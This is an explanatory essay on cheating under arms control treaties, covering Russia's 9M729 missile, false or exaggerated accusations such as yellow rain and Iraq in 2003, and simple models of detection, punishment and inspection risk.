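The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed the same missiles on ships and aircraft. It also let each side test sea- and air-launched cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land. By the American account, which Podvig and Woolf set out, Russia used this exemption to disguise its tests of the 9M729 cruise missile. It flew the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and fired it only to shorter distances from the mobile launcher that would carry it in service. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but once Russia had tested the missile to the longer range, it could not lawfully put it on a mobile ground launcher. Russia apparently replied that the missile it had flown from the fixed launcher was a different one.

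On-site inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States depended on its own intelligence. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a State Department paper, dates the missile's secret development to the mid-2000s and its first flight tests to 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia continued the program and deployed several battalions of the missile.

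Russia denied the charge throughout and complained that the United States had published no evidence. The United States first publicly named the missile in late 2017 and first publicly described the alleged tests in November 2018. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never released it. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's launch tube near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres.

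Russia also accused the United States of violations, including using intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile defence tests and using armed drones. Its most serious complaint was that the launchers at American missile defence sites in Europe could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied this, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it test-fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher of the same family. This made the Russian complaint look more plausible, although the Pentagon said the test launcher differed from those in Europe.

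The war in Ukraine has provided evidence about the missile's range. Ukrainian officials said that Russia fired the 9M729 twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukrainian prosecutors say that one flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October before hitting a house near Lviv and killing five people. In *Exclusive-Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, Balmforth (2026) reports that independent analysts who examined photographs of debris thought it very probably came from the 9M729, though Reuters could not verify where the photographs were taken. Unless Russia greatly extended the range after 2019, its figure of 480 kilometres was false.

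The 9M729 added little to what Russia could already do. Russia's ship-launched Kalibr and air-launched Kh-101 could reach targets all over Ukraine and much of Europe. The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis told Reuters that the 9M729 let Russia attack from slightly different directions and gave it more missiles to draw on. The truck that launches it is also easier to hide than a bomber or a warship and can fire from deep inside Russia. In a war with NATO, launchers that survived the first days might matter militarily. In Ukraine, the known 9M729 launches are a tiny fraction of the many thousands of drones and missiles Russia has fired.

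Russia's violation hurt it mainly if it wanted to keep the treaty, and it may not have. Ford writes that by 2004 Moscow was open about wanting to end or change it. The American withdrawal freed Russia from the limits without Russia having to leave first. It also freed the United States, which sent a ground-based launcher for Tomahawks to the Philippines in 2024. Several European countries are now trying to acquire long-range missiles of their own. With the treaty over, Russia no longer had to hide missiles that broke its limits. In November 2024 it first fired a second missile that the treaty would have banned, the ballistic Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

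## What happened when accusations of cheating were false or exaggerated?

Later evidence from Ukraine largely supported the American charge about the 9M729 missile, but other accusations of cheating proved exaggerated or false once someone could check them. A government has to decide how to respond to a suspicious report before it knows whether the report is accurate.

### Japan's Pacific islands

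After the First World War, Japan governed former German islands in the Pacific, including the Marshalls, the Carolines and most of the Marianas, under a League of Nations mandate that prohibited fortifications and military bases. For most of the interwar period, many American naval officers believed that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands. They had little evidence except that Japan discouraged foreign visitors and kept foreign warships away. When Earl Ellis, an American marine officer, died on Palau in 1923 during a spying trip, many Americans suspected murder.

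Historians who later studied Japanese records found little purely military construction before about 1939. During the 1930s Japan built harbours, fuel tanks and airfields that had civilian uses but could also serve a fleet, which at most evaded its promises. The bases it built just before the Pacific war did break them, so the accusation came true after being wrong for well over a decade. The false accusation did little harm because Washington never acted on it.

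### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said the United States had physical evidence that communist forces in South-East Asia were using toxins made by moulds. The United States said the Soviet Union had supplied the toxins, and by 1982 it blamed chemical and toxin attacks for more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. A university laboratory had found mould toxins in samples from the region.

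The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues argued that the yellow spots were bee faeces. The spots were full of pollen, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In 1984, in Thailand, Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley saw wild honeybees fly out together and drop showers of yellow faeces from too high up for people to notice the bees. American and British government laboratories also tested many samples and did not confirm the toxin findings.

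The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some researchers still defend it. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued that the refugees' accounts and medical records were consistent with deliberate attacks. Bee droppings explain the spots much better than they explain the reported deaths, and Laotian and Vietnamese forces certainly attacked the Hmong. But without reliable toxin findings, there is little evidence that the Soviet Union supplied a toxin weapon.

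The charge damaged American credibility. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, writes that many allies concluded that the United States could not be trusted to get its evidence right. He sees similar damage from 1998, when the United States bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant and failed to persuade critics that the plant had been making weapons. He adds that allies sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

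In the 1980s this loss of trust helped the Soviet Union, which did have a huge biological weapons programme. Debunking one charge also did not show that the next was false. Meselson had found the Soviet story about contaminated meat at Sverdlovsk plausible, but he later led the study that disproved it.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. From 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit at Semipalatinsk, its test site in Kazakhstan.

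The charge depended on a conversion. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, Y, in kilotons, from the magnitude, m, of the seismic waves it produces:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here b is about 0.75, and a depends on the geology. The United States knew the value of a for its own test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is older and colder and transmits them better, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude there. Analysts had to correct for this difference, and if their correction was too small by 0.2 of a magnitude unit, they would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like a test of 277 kilotons.

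Hafemeister (2005), who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the American correction was much too small. The geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had already argued for a larger one by 1987, when the agencies split evenly over whether a violation was probable. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office thought it was, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan sided with the agencies that thought a violation was probable.

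In 1988 American scientists measured a test at Semipalatinsk directly, using a cable buried near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed reveals the yield. The result supported the larger correction, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes the administration had used the charge to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. That is one participant's opinion, but the dispute did help delay ratification of the 1974 treaty until 1990.

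Doubtful charges like this one appeared alongside sound ones. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) reported that a White House study in January 1984 accused the Soviet Union of breaking five treaty provisions and of "almost certainly" or "probably" breaking four more. The study was right about the Krasnoyarsk radar but called its evidence on some missile charges "somewhat ambiguous".

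A government can also exaggerate by listing trivial breaches at length. In 1993 a report to Congress listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty, including two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed. Hafemeister complains that it gave about four pages to violations and a fifth of a page to compliance, although the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. The report's more serious charge was that Moscow had probably violated the treaty by transferring 72 missiles to its allies without declaring them.

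### The tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the American press reported that intelligence agencies had found a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Satellite images showed thousands of workers digging, and officials suspected a hidden reactor or reprocessing plant that would break the Agreed Framework. North Korea denied this and demanded $300 million for a visit. It agreed to a visit in March 1999, at about the time the United States promised more food aid. Washington said the aid was not payment for the visit.

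American inspectors visited the site that May and found a large complex of unfinished, empty tunnels. North Korea had had months to remove equipment, but it could not easily have changed the layout, which the State Department judged unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit in 2000 found nothing new. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. The suspicion led the United States to give North Korea some food aid and made Congress more hostile to the Agreed Framework, but the agreement survived.

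### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They estimated its chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, but admitted they had little specific information about it. The British government said in a dossier that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

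Much of the evidence was weak.

- **Aluminium tubes.** The CIA said that Iraq was buying them for centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought they were for artillery rockets, which proved correct.
- **Mobile biological laboratories.** This claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question before the war. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up.
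- **Uranium from Niger.** The IAEA examined documents that supposedly recorded a sale and quickly found that they were forgeries.
- **Unexplained materials.** Iraq still could not account for the growth medium and chemicals missing from its declarations in the 1990s.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. A new commission, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles under the former IAEA head Hans Blix, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, some of them suggested by Western intelligence. It found fewer than twenty empty chemical warheads. It also found that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security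 Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

Blix was more guarded. In January he had said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he later wrote that he had privately suspected it of keeping weapons. Koch and colleagues note that Blix, as UNMOVIC's chairman, emphasized non-compliance more than the head of the IAEA did. They suggest that the two may have differed on how strictly to apply the rules, or that Iraq may have been more open about its nuclear work since Hussein Kamel defected.

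After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more than a thousand staff. Its first leader, David Kay, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". In its main report, published that autumn under his successor, Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, and judged that it had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s. American troops found several thousand chemical munitions over the following years, but Iraq had made them before 1991 and many were corroded or leaking.

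The Duelfer report concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, although investigators found no written plan. Iraq had also broken UN restrictions on missile range and imports. But Western governments had accused Iraq of having weapons ready for use, and that accusation was false.

### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

Iraq's earlier cheating and its secret destruction of weapons in 1991 made its later denials hard to believe. Its December 2002 declaration ran to about 12,000 pages but mostly repeated old material. A truthful declaration would have looked much the same, since Iraq had little new to declare.

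Iraqi scientists later told American investigators that one of the gaps existed because they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened of him to tell the inspectors where. In 2002, Iraqi officers also searched their bases for leftovers and old documents that might cause trouble. Powell played intercepted recordings of officers discussing clearing a site and deleting references to nerve agents, and presented them as evidence of concealment. Captured records and interviews suggest that the officers may have been trying to comply.

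Duelfer's group also thought that Saddam had deliberately maintained some doubt to deter Iran. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Braut-Hegghammer has since questioned how deliberate this was. In her account, Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past lies would bring more punishment, and they struggled to make frightened subordinates cooperate with inspectors. The two explanations are compatible, but hers fits the final months better, when Saddam was letting inspectors into his palaces and had more to fear from the United States than from Iran.

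By the time American forces left Iraq in 2011, almost 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died. Iraq's alleged weapons were the main public justification for the war, but the mistaken intelligence was not its only cause, because some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. Koch and colleagues, who generally favour firm enforcement, write that the invasion settled the compliance issues but "the price was enormous".

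Winning support for later charges also became harder. After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, the British government asked Parliament to support a military response in principle. Many members cited Iraq, and the motion failed by 285 votes to 272.

### The current charges about secret nuclear tests

The United States now accuses Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons in secret. Both have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. Signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and the nuclear powers have said that they observe moratoriums on testing.

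Since 2019, the United States has accused Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports a later US finding that Russian activities were inconsistent with a "zero yield" standard. Russia denies the charge. TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* says that the test ban treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, confirmed Russia's compliance in 2019. But the CTBTO could not have confirmed compliance, because its sensors cannot reliably detect explosions below about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent.

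The charge that China secretly tested nuclear weapons is newer. In 2019 the State Department expressed only "concerns", and its April 2025 compliance report did not mention such tests, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, said China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its activities by "decoupling". *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) explains this as exploding a device in a large cavern to weaken the seismic signal. China called the charge a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

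The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, and that those data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. An American official said the same day that the signal, of magnitude 2.75, was not consistent with an earthquake. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It thought that the signal could fit an explosion, but that a natural earthquake could produce a similar pattern.

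Exploding the device in an underground cavity, known as decoupling, could explain why the signal was so weak. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) cites an American scientific review which found that a cavity in hard rock, like the rock at China's test site, might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. A hidden test was therefore possible, but this is not evidence that one took place. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way.

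The governments may also disagree about what is forbidden. In *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion and that Russia and China may think it permits very small chain reactions. Liang writes that the negotiating parties all understood the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. If Lewis is right, some of the alleged tests might have taken place, but the states that conducted them might consider them legal.

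The United States has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge the accusation, and on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. The accusation has also weakened American restraint. In February a senior official said that the United States was ready to conduct its own low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). By early October it was not known to have done so. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, and that Washington was preparing a proposal to verify that nobody was conducting low-yield tests. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November but promised only further dialogue on nuclear risks, as Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic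 Summit*.

### Why most alarms can be false

A good detection system can produce more false alarms than true ones if few parties cheat. Suppose that 5 per cent of parties are cheating, and that an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of the cheats but also for 10 per cent of the innocent. Among 1,000 parties, the results would be:

| | Parties | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 50 | 45 |
| Innocent | 950 | 95 |
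| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are true. The innocent so outnumber the cheats that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

A second alarm helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first alarm's. It would go off for about 40 of the 45 cheats but only 9 or 10 of the 95 innocent parties, so about 81 per cent of the parties that set off both alarms would be cheating. The errors in the American case against Iraq were not independent. Separate reports about tubes, laboratories and uranium seemed to corroborate one another, but analysts had interpreted each one on the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons.

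Their assumption had some basis, since Iraq had cheated before. If half of the parties with a record like Iraq's were cheating, 90 per cent of the alarms about them would be true. The actual share of cheaters is unknown. Koch and colleagues write that agreements that were never violated are "rare indeed", but they count any violation by any party over an agreement's whole life. The chance that a particular party is cheating in a particular year must be lower, so their statement doesn't show that the share is much higher than 5 per cent.

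A warning sign is also no evidence of cheating if it is as likely to appear for innocent countries as for guilty ones. Iraq's missing records were nearly useless as evidence for this reason. Once Iraq had destroyed weapons without keeping proof, its accounts would have had gaps whether or not any weapons remained. The gaps justified further investigation, but they were only weak evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

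### Whether missed violations cost more

Supporters of firm enforcement can reply that many false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid one missed violation, which may be catastrophic. Koch and colleagues argue that Germany's unresolved breaches of Versailles contributed significantly to the outbreak of the Second World War.

In the example, there are 95 false alarms for every 45 true ones, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a response prevents, on average, more than 2.1 times as much harm in a true case as it causes in a false one. Asking for an inspection easily meets this condition because it does little harm to an innocent party. An invasion is much less likely to meet it because it may do as much harm as the violation it is meant to stop.

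Britain and France had warning of Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty in time to respond, so Versailles is also a poor example of a missed violation. They lacked the will to act, and a lower threshold for raising alarms would not have changed that.

The comparison is harder when a government that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to respond. But the United States had no sign in 2003 that Iraq was about to gain a decisive advantage, and inspectors were already in the country. On 7 March, thirteen days before the invasion began, Blix told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

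## What decided whether cheating paid?

Some violators gained from cheating on arms control agreements, and others lost heavily. The table compares ten cases. "Years hidden" is the time from the start of the violation until another government challenged it or could prove it. The last column is a judgement of whether the violator did better or worse than if it had kept the agreement.

| Case | Secret gain | Years hidden | Use made of it | Response | Net result |
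|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, to 1935 | Designs, trained men, submarine parts | 5 at most | Base for open rearmament | Protests; inspectors left in 1927 | Gain, mostly from later open building |
| Japan, naval limits | 3 to 5% more tonnage | Until the limits lapsed in 1936 | Cruisers fought in 1942 | None | Small gain, partly lost to unsafe ships |
| Soviet biological weapons | Huge capacity to make agents, few means of delivery | 4 before strong suspicion, 14 before proof | None | Private protests, then aid | No military gain |
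| Krasnoyarsk radar | None, since it never operated | 2 to 2.5 | Failed bargaining chip | Public accusations, pressure in treaty talks | Loss |
| Iraq, nuclear, to 1991 | Trained staff, a few grams of material | About 10 | None | War and embargo over Kuwait, then intrusive inspections | Heavy loss |
| North Korea, to 2003 | Perhaps 6 to 9 kg of plutonium, centrifuge technology | About 3 for the plutonium | Bargaining, then base for an open arsenal | Aid for a freeze, later sanctions | Nuclear weapons, at great economic cost |
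| Iran, to 2025 | Centrifuge technology, some weapons research | Until 2002 and 2009 for its two main plants | Base for open enrichment | Sanctions, then bombing | Heavy loss so far |
| Libya, nuclear | Centrifuge parts, warhead drawings | About 6 | Traded for better relations | Seizure of a shipment, then a deal | Roughly even |
| Syria, chemical, from 2013 | Bombs and the means to make sarin | About 12 before physical proof | Attacks on towns | Limited air strikes | Little gain, little punishment |
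| Russia, 9M729 | A missile much like its legal ones | About 5 | Fired at Ukraine after the treaty ended | American withdrawal | Small gain, but rivals also became free to build |

How long a violation stayed hidden does little to explain whether it paid. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for longer than most violators hid their cheating, but never got any military use out of it. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months, but the country is now a nuclear power.

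Whether a state gained from cheating depended largely on what other governments did once they knew, and less on how much it had produced in secret. Germany and North Korea gained the most because their secret work gave them a base for a much larger open buildup, which other governments did not stop. Iran also had such a base, but Israel and the United States bombed what it had built.

### Detection is not enough

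Around 1960, debate about a nuclear test ban focused mostly on how to detect secret tests. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it expected the consequences to outweigh its gain. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

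Iklé developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts quotes at length. He expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not want to risk more important policies to punish a cheat.

Restoring the military balance would not deter a violator either. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even": an undetected violation gives it an advantage, and a detected one leaves it where it would have been without an agreement.

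Only a response that leaves the violator worse off than before it cheated can change this calculation. Iklé had in mind a military build-up that would more than offset the violation and might eventually put the violator at a disadvantage. But the injured country would have to pay for the build-up and risk an arms race, so a violator might reasonably doubt that the country would follow through.

### When does cheating pay?

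A simple calculation shows how detection and punishment work together. Let p be the probability that other states detect the violation in time to respond, G the gain from undetected cheating, L the penalty if they detect it, and C the value of complying. Cheating pays if

(1 − p)G − pL > C

which is the same as

p < (G − C) / (G + L).

The numbers below are invented for illustration. All values are relative to having no agreement, so a penalty of zero means the response only restores the balance.

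| Gain (G) | Penalty (L) | Value of complying (C) | Cheating pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.94 |

Inspectors with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation would deter cheating in the first row but not in the others. In the last row, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to about 240 for the same chance of detection to deter cheating. If a violation could bring a very large gain, the other parties need either near-certain detection or a very severe response to deter it.

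The formula assumes that a violator loses its whole gain when it is caught, but violators often keep some of it. North Korea kept its hidden plutonium, and Germany kept its trained men. If the violator in the first row could keep half its gain after detection, cheating would pay up to a detection probability of 0.90 instead of 0.60. If it could keep everything, cheating would pay even if detection were certain, because 100 minus a penalty of 50 is still more than 10.

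According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet planners of the Krasnoyarsk radar expected quick detection but misjudged the response. Deterrence depends on the penalty a government expects when it decides to cheat, so a severe penalty it did not foresee comes too late to deter it.

Whether cheating pays also depends on how much a government values complying. Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to break agreements that others forced on them, as the Allies did to Germany in 1919 and the Security Council did to Iraq in 1991. Such a government may think complying leaves it worse off than having no agreement. If complying is worth −20 instead of 10, the threshold in the first row rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

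Koch and colleagues suggest that differences in stakes and resolve may be the most important influence. In three of their four cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the other parties cared about stopping it. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because historians often judge a government's resolve by what it eventually did, so the side that prevailed tends to look more determined.

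### Why responses are often weak

Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts asked whether governments had become better at responding to cheating. By then, many treaties had their own commissions or inspectors, the Security Council had become the last resort for the most serious violations, and governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. But Roberts found few examples of anyone restoring compliance, except where the violator's government had changed, as in Russia. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed, even though the circumstances had changed fundamentally.

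One reason he gives is that a violation of a treaty with many members threatens some of them more than others. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. A state that does not feel threatened has little reason to take on the burden of punishing a violator.

It may also be impossible for the other side to restore the balance with the same type of weapon. The United States had given up its own biological weapons and was not going to rebuild them in response to Russia's.

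Some American critics of arms control put more of the blame on their own government. In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the analyst Michaela Dodge calls the American record of enforcement "abysmal". She argues that a government that has invested in a treaty may be reluctant to admit that the other side is breaking it, and may fear that punishing the violation would destroy what is left of the agreement. A later paper from the institute (2026) says that the United States typically keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

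The mild response to the Soviet biological weapons programme gives this some support. But the United States abandoned the SALT II limits and the INF Treaty, both times citing violations by Moscow.

It can also make sense to stay in a treaty that the other side is violating. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but still got important information through the treaty about Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. Information from treaty monitoring is also easier to share with allies than secret intelligence.

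Egel and Vaynman add that cheating need not prevent new agreements, since the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the Krasnoyarsk dispute was unresolved. Their claim that Soviet violations did not lead to the collapse of SALT II is less convincing, because Reagan cited such violations when he abandoned the treaty's limits.

Roberts feared that lasting failure in both Iraq and North Korea would persuade other states that treaties could not protect them and that they needed their own weapons. Iraq turned out to have disarmed, so only the North Korean half of his scenario came true. Egel and Vaynman point out that no rush for nuclear weapons followed North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So far, a weak response to one violator has not encouraged many others.

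Governments can make a response to violations more likely. Koch and colleagues recommend working out in advance which violations are likely and how to respond. They acknowledge that a government may not want others to know it is preparing for its partner to cheat, but argue that disclosing these preparations would help deter cheating. Egel and Vaynman recommend writing penalties into the agreement, so that the other parties can punish a violation without leaving. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, allowed the other parties to restore sanctions.

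### Which violations deserve a response?

Governments have to decide which violations are worth the trouble of punishing. During the Cold War, American officials and politicians argued about whether only militarily significant violations mattered. Roberts describes two extremes. Some people thought arms control was a dangerous delusion and that a totalitarian state was bound to cheat. Others dismissed most accusations as attempts to wreck arms control by dramatising minor violations.

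Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised the SALT negotiators, was a severe critic of arms control, but even he complained that the debate about Soviet violations was full of "legalistic trivia". He thought it distracted people from the state of America's own forces after two decades of arms control.

It makes sense to concentrate on significant violations because responding to a minor one can do more harm than the violation itself. Leaving the INF Treaty over two missiles that should have been removed from a base, for example, would have made little sense. But a violator that gets away with several small breaches will expect a lower penalty for a large one, and the second row of the table shows how much that can matter.

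Krasnoyarsk gives some support to those who wanted a response to every violation. The radar had little military value, but the United States kept demanding its removal for six years and succeeded. But the radar's low value also made it easier for Moscow to give up. The same persistence might have achieved much less against a weapon the Soviet leadership considered essential.

In a treaty with many members, it also matters who decides whether a violation is significant. A few North Korean bombs are a grave threat to South Korea but of little military importance to Brazil.

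### How inspection can put a state at risk

The other way to deter cheating is to improve detection, usually by giving inspectors more access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse. Inspectors who can see whether a military base contains banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to let the other side see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it could exploit what it learns.

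Their model has two states. One can try to arm, and the other monitors it and can respond by attacking or by arming itself. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to attempt to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the other state learns of it immediately, but too late to prevent it. If it fails, monitoring reveals the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will not cheat secretly if

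[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λA − k.

S is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both states arms spending and conflict. The monitoring state can offer at most S as a reward for compliance, and the violator loses that reward if it is caught. A is how much better off the violator would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that λ is 0.2, k is 2 and S is 40. Monitoring then has to reveal at least 31 per cent of failed attempts if A is 100, and at least 94 per cent if A is 200. If any inspection revealing more than 70 per cent would also expose enough military secrets to make an attack attractive, an agreement is possible when A is 100, but no level of inspection would work when A is 200.

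In the model, an agreement would always be possible without this danger, however tempting it was to cheat. The states could increase inspection until cheating was almost certain to fail. If one did cheat, the other would find out at once and, the model assumes, could respond as quickly as it could have without an agreement. That assumption is doubtful in practice, because a country that has closed shipyards or dismissed weapons designers under a treaty will respond more slowly than one that never signed.

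Naval limits fit the theory well. In the early 1930s the British government opposed the inspections needed to limit armies and air forces, partly because they would have revealed how low its own military stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval powers did limit large warships, because spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. The Admiralty knew that small excesses in tonnage would escape notice. It thought large ones would be obvious, but Bismarck exceeded the limit by almost a fifth without being detected.

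The INF negotiations show that better-designed inspections can reduce the danger of exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. The United States had also developed a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

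Coe and Vaynman also apply their theory to Iraq. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security organisation that both concealed weapons work and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the government.

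This is a strong addition to the reasons other historians have given for Iraq's obstruction, such as fear of punishment for past lies. But it explains Iraq's obstruction in the later 1990s better than in the first years after the Gulf War, when Iraq really was hiding weapons programmes.

### The cases missing from the record

If Coe and Vaynman are right, states often fail to agree on limits for the weapons that would be most tempting to hide and most dangerous to inspect. Past agreements are therefore not a representative sample of the ones states might want in future.

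The known violations are not a fair sample either, since violations that were never discovered are missing. Baker gives two reasons to think that few states have built nuclear weapons without the world finding out. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and a new government may reveal what its predecessor hid, as happened in South Africa. The first reason does not apply to every weapon, as the hidden chemical weapons stocks in Libya and Syria show.

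States that comply are studied less than states that cheat. Suppose ten governments are tempted to break a treaty and inspections deter eight of them. Historians will write about the other two, and because inspections deterred neither, they could easily conclude that inspections never work.

High compliance can be misleading as well. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often keep agreements because the agreements require little that the states would not have done anyway. If a state gains 10 by keeping a treaty, gains 12 by cheating undetected and loses 50 if caught, cheating pays only when the chance of detection is below about 3 per cent. Almost any state would comply, even if the inspectors were incompetent. Agreements that require more create a stronger temptation to cheat and need stronger enforcement, so a good record under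 an undemanding treaty does not show that states would keep a demanding one.

These problems help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Baker compared verification systems for nuclear agreements that stop the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian forces, or ban tests. He found that the strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure. Koch and colleagues found that nothing deterred the violations in their four cases.

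Baker examined whether verification detected serious violations, while Koch and colleagues examined whether anything prevented them. Krasnoyarsk therefore counts as a late success for detection and a failure of deterrence.

They also chose their cases differently. Koch and colleagues selected four known violations, so their sample could not include any that deterrence had prevented. They acknowledge that the sample may be skewed, but reply that few agreements have avoided violation altogether. That does not show how many other violations deterrence prevented.

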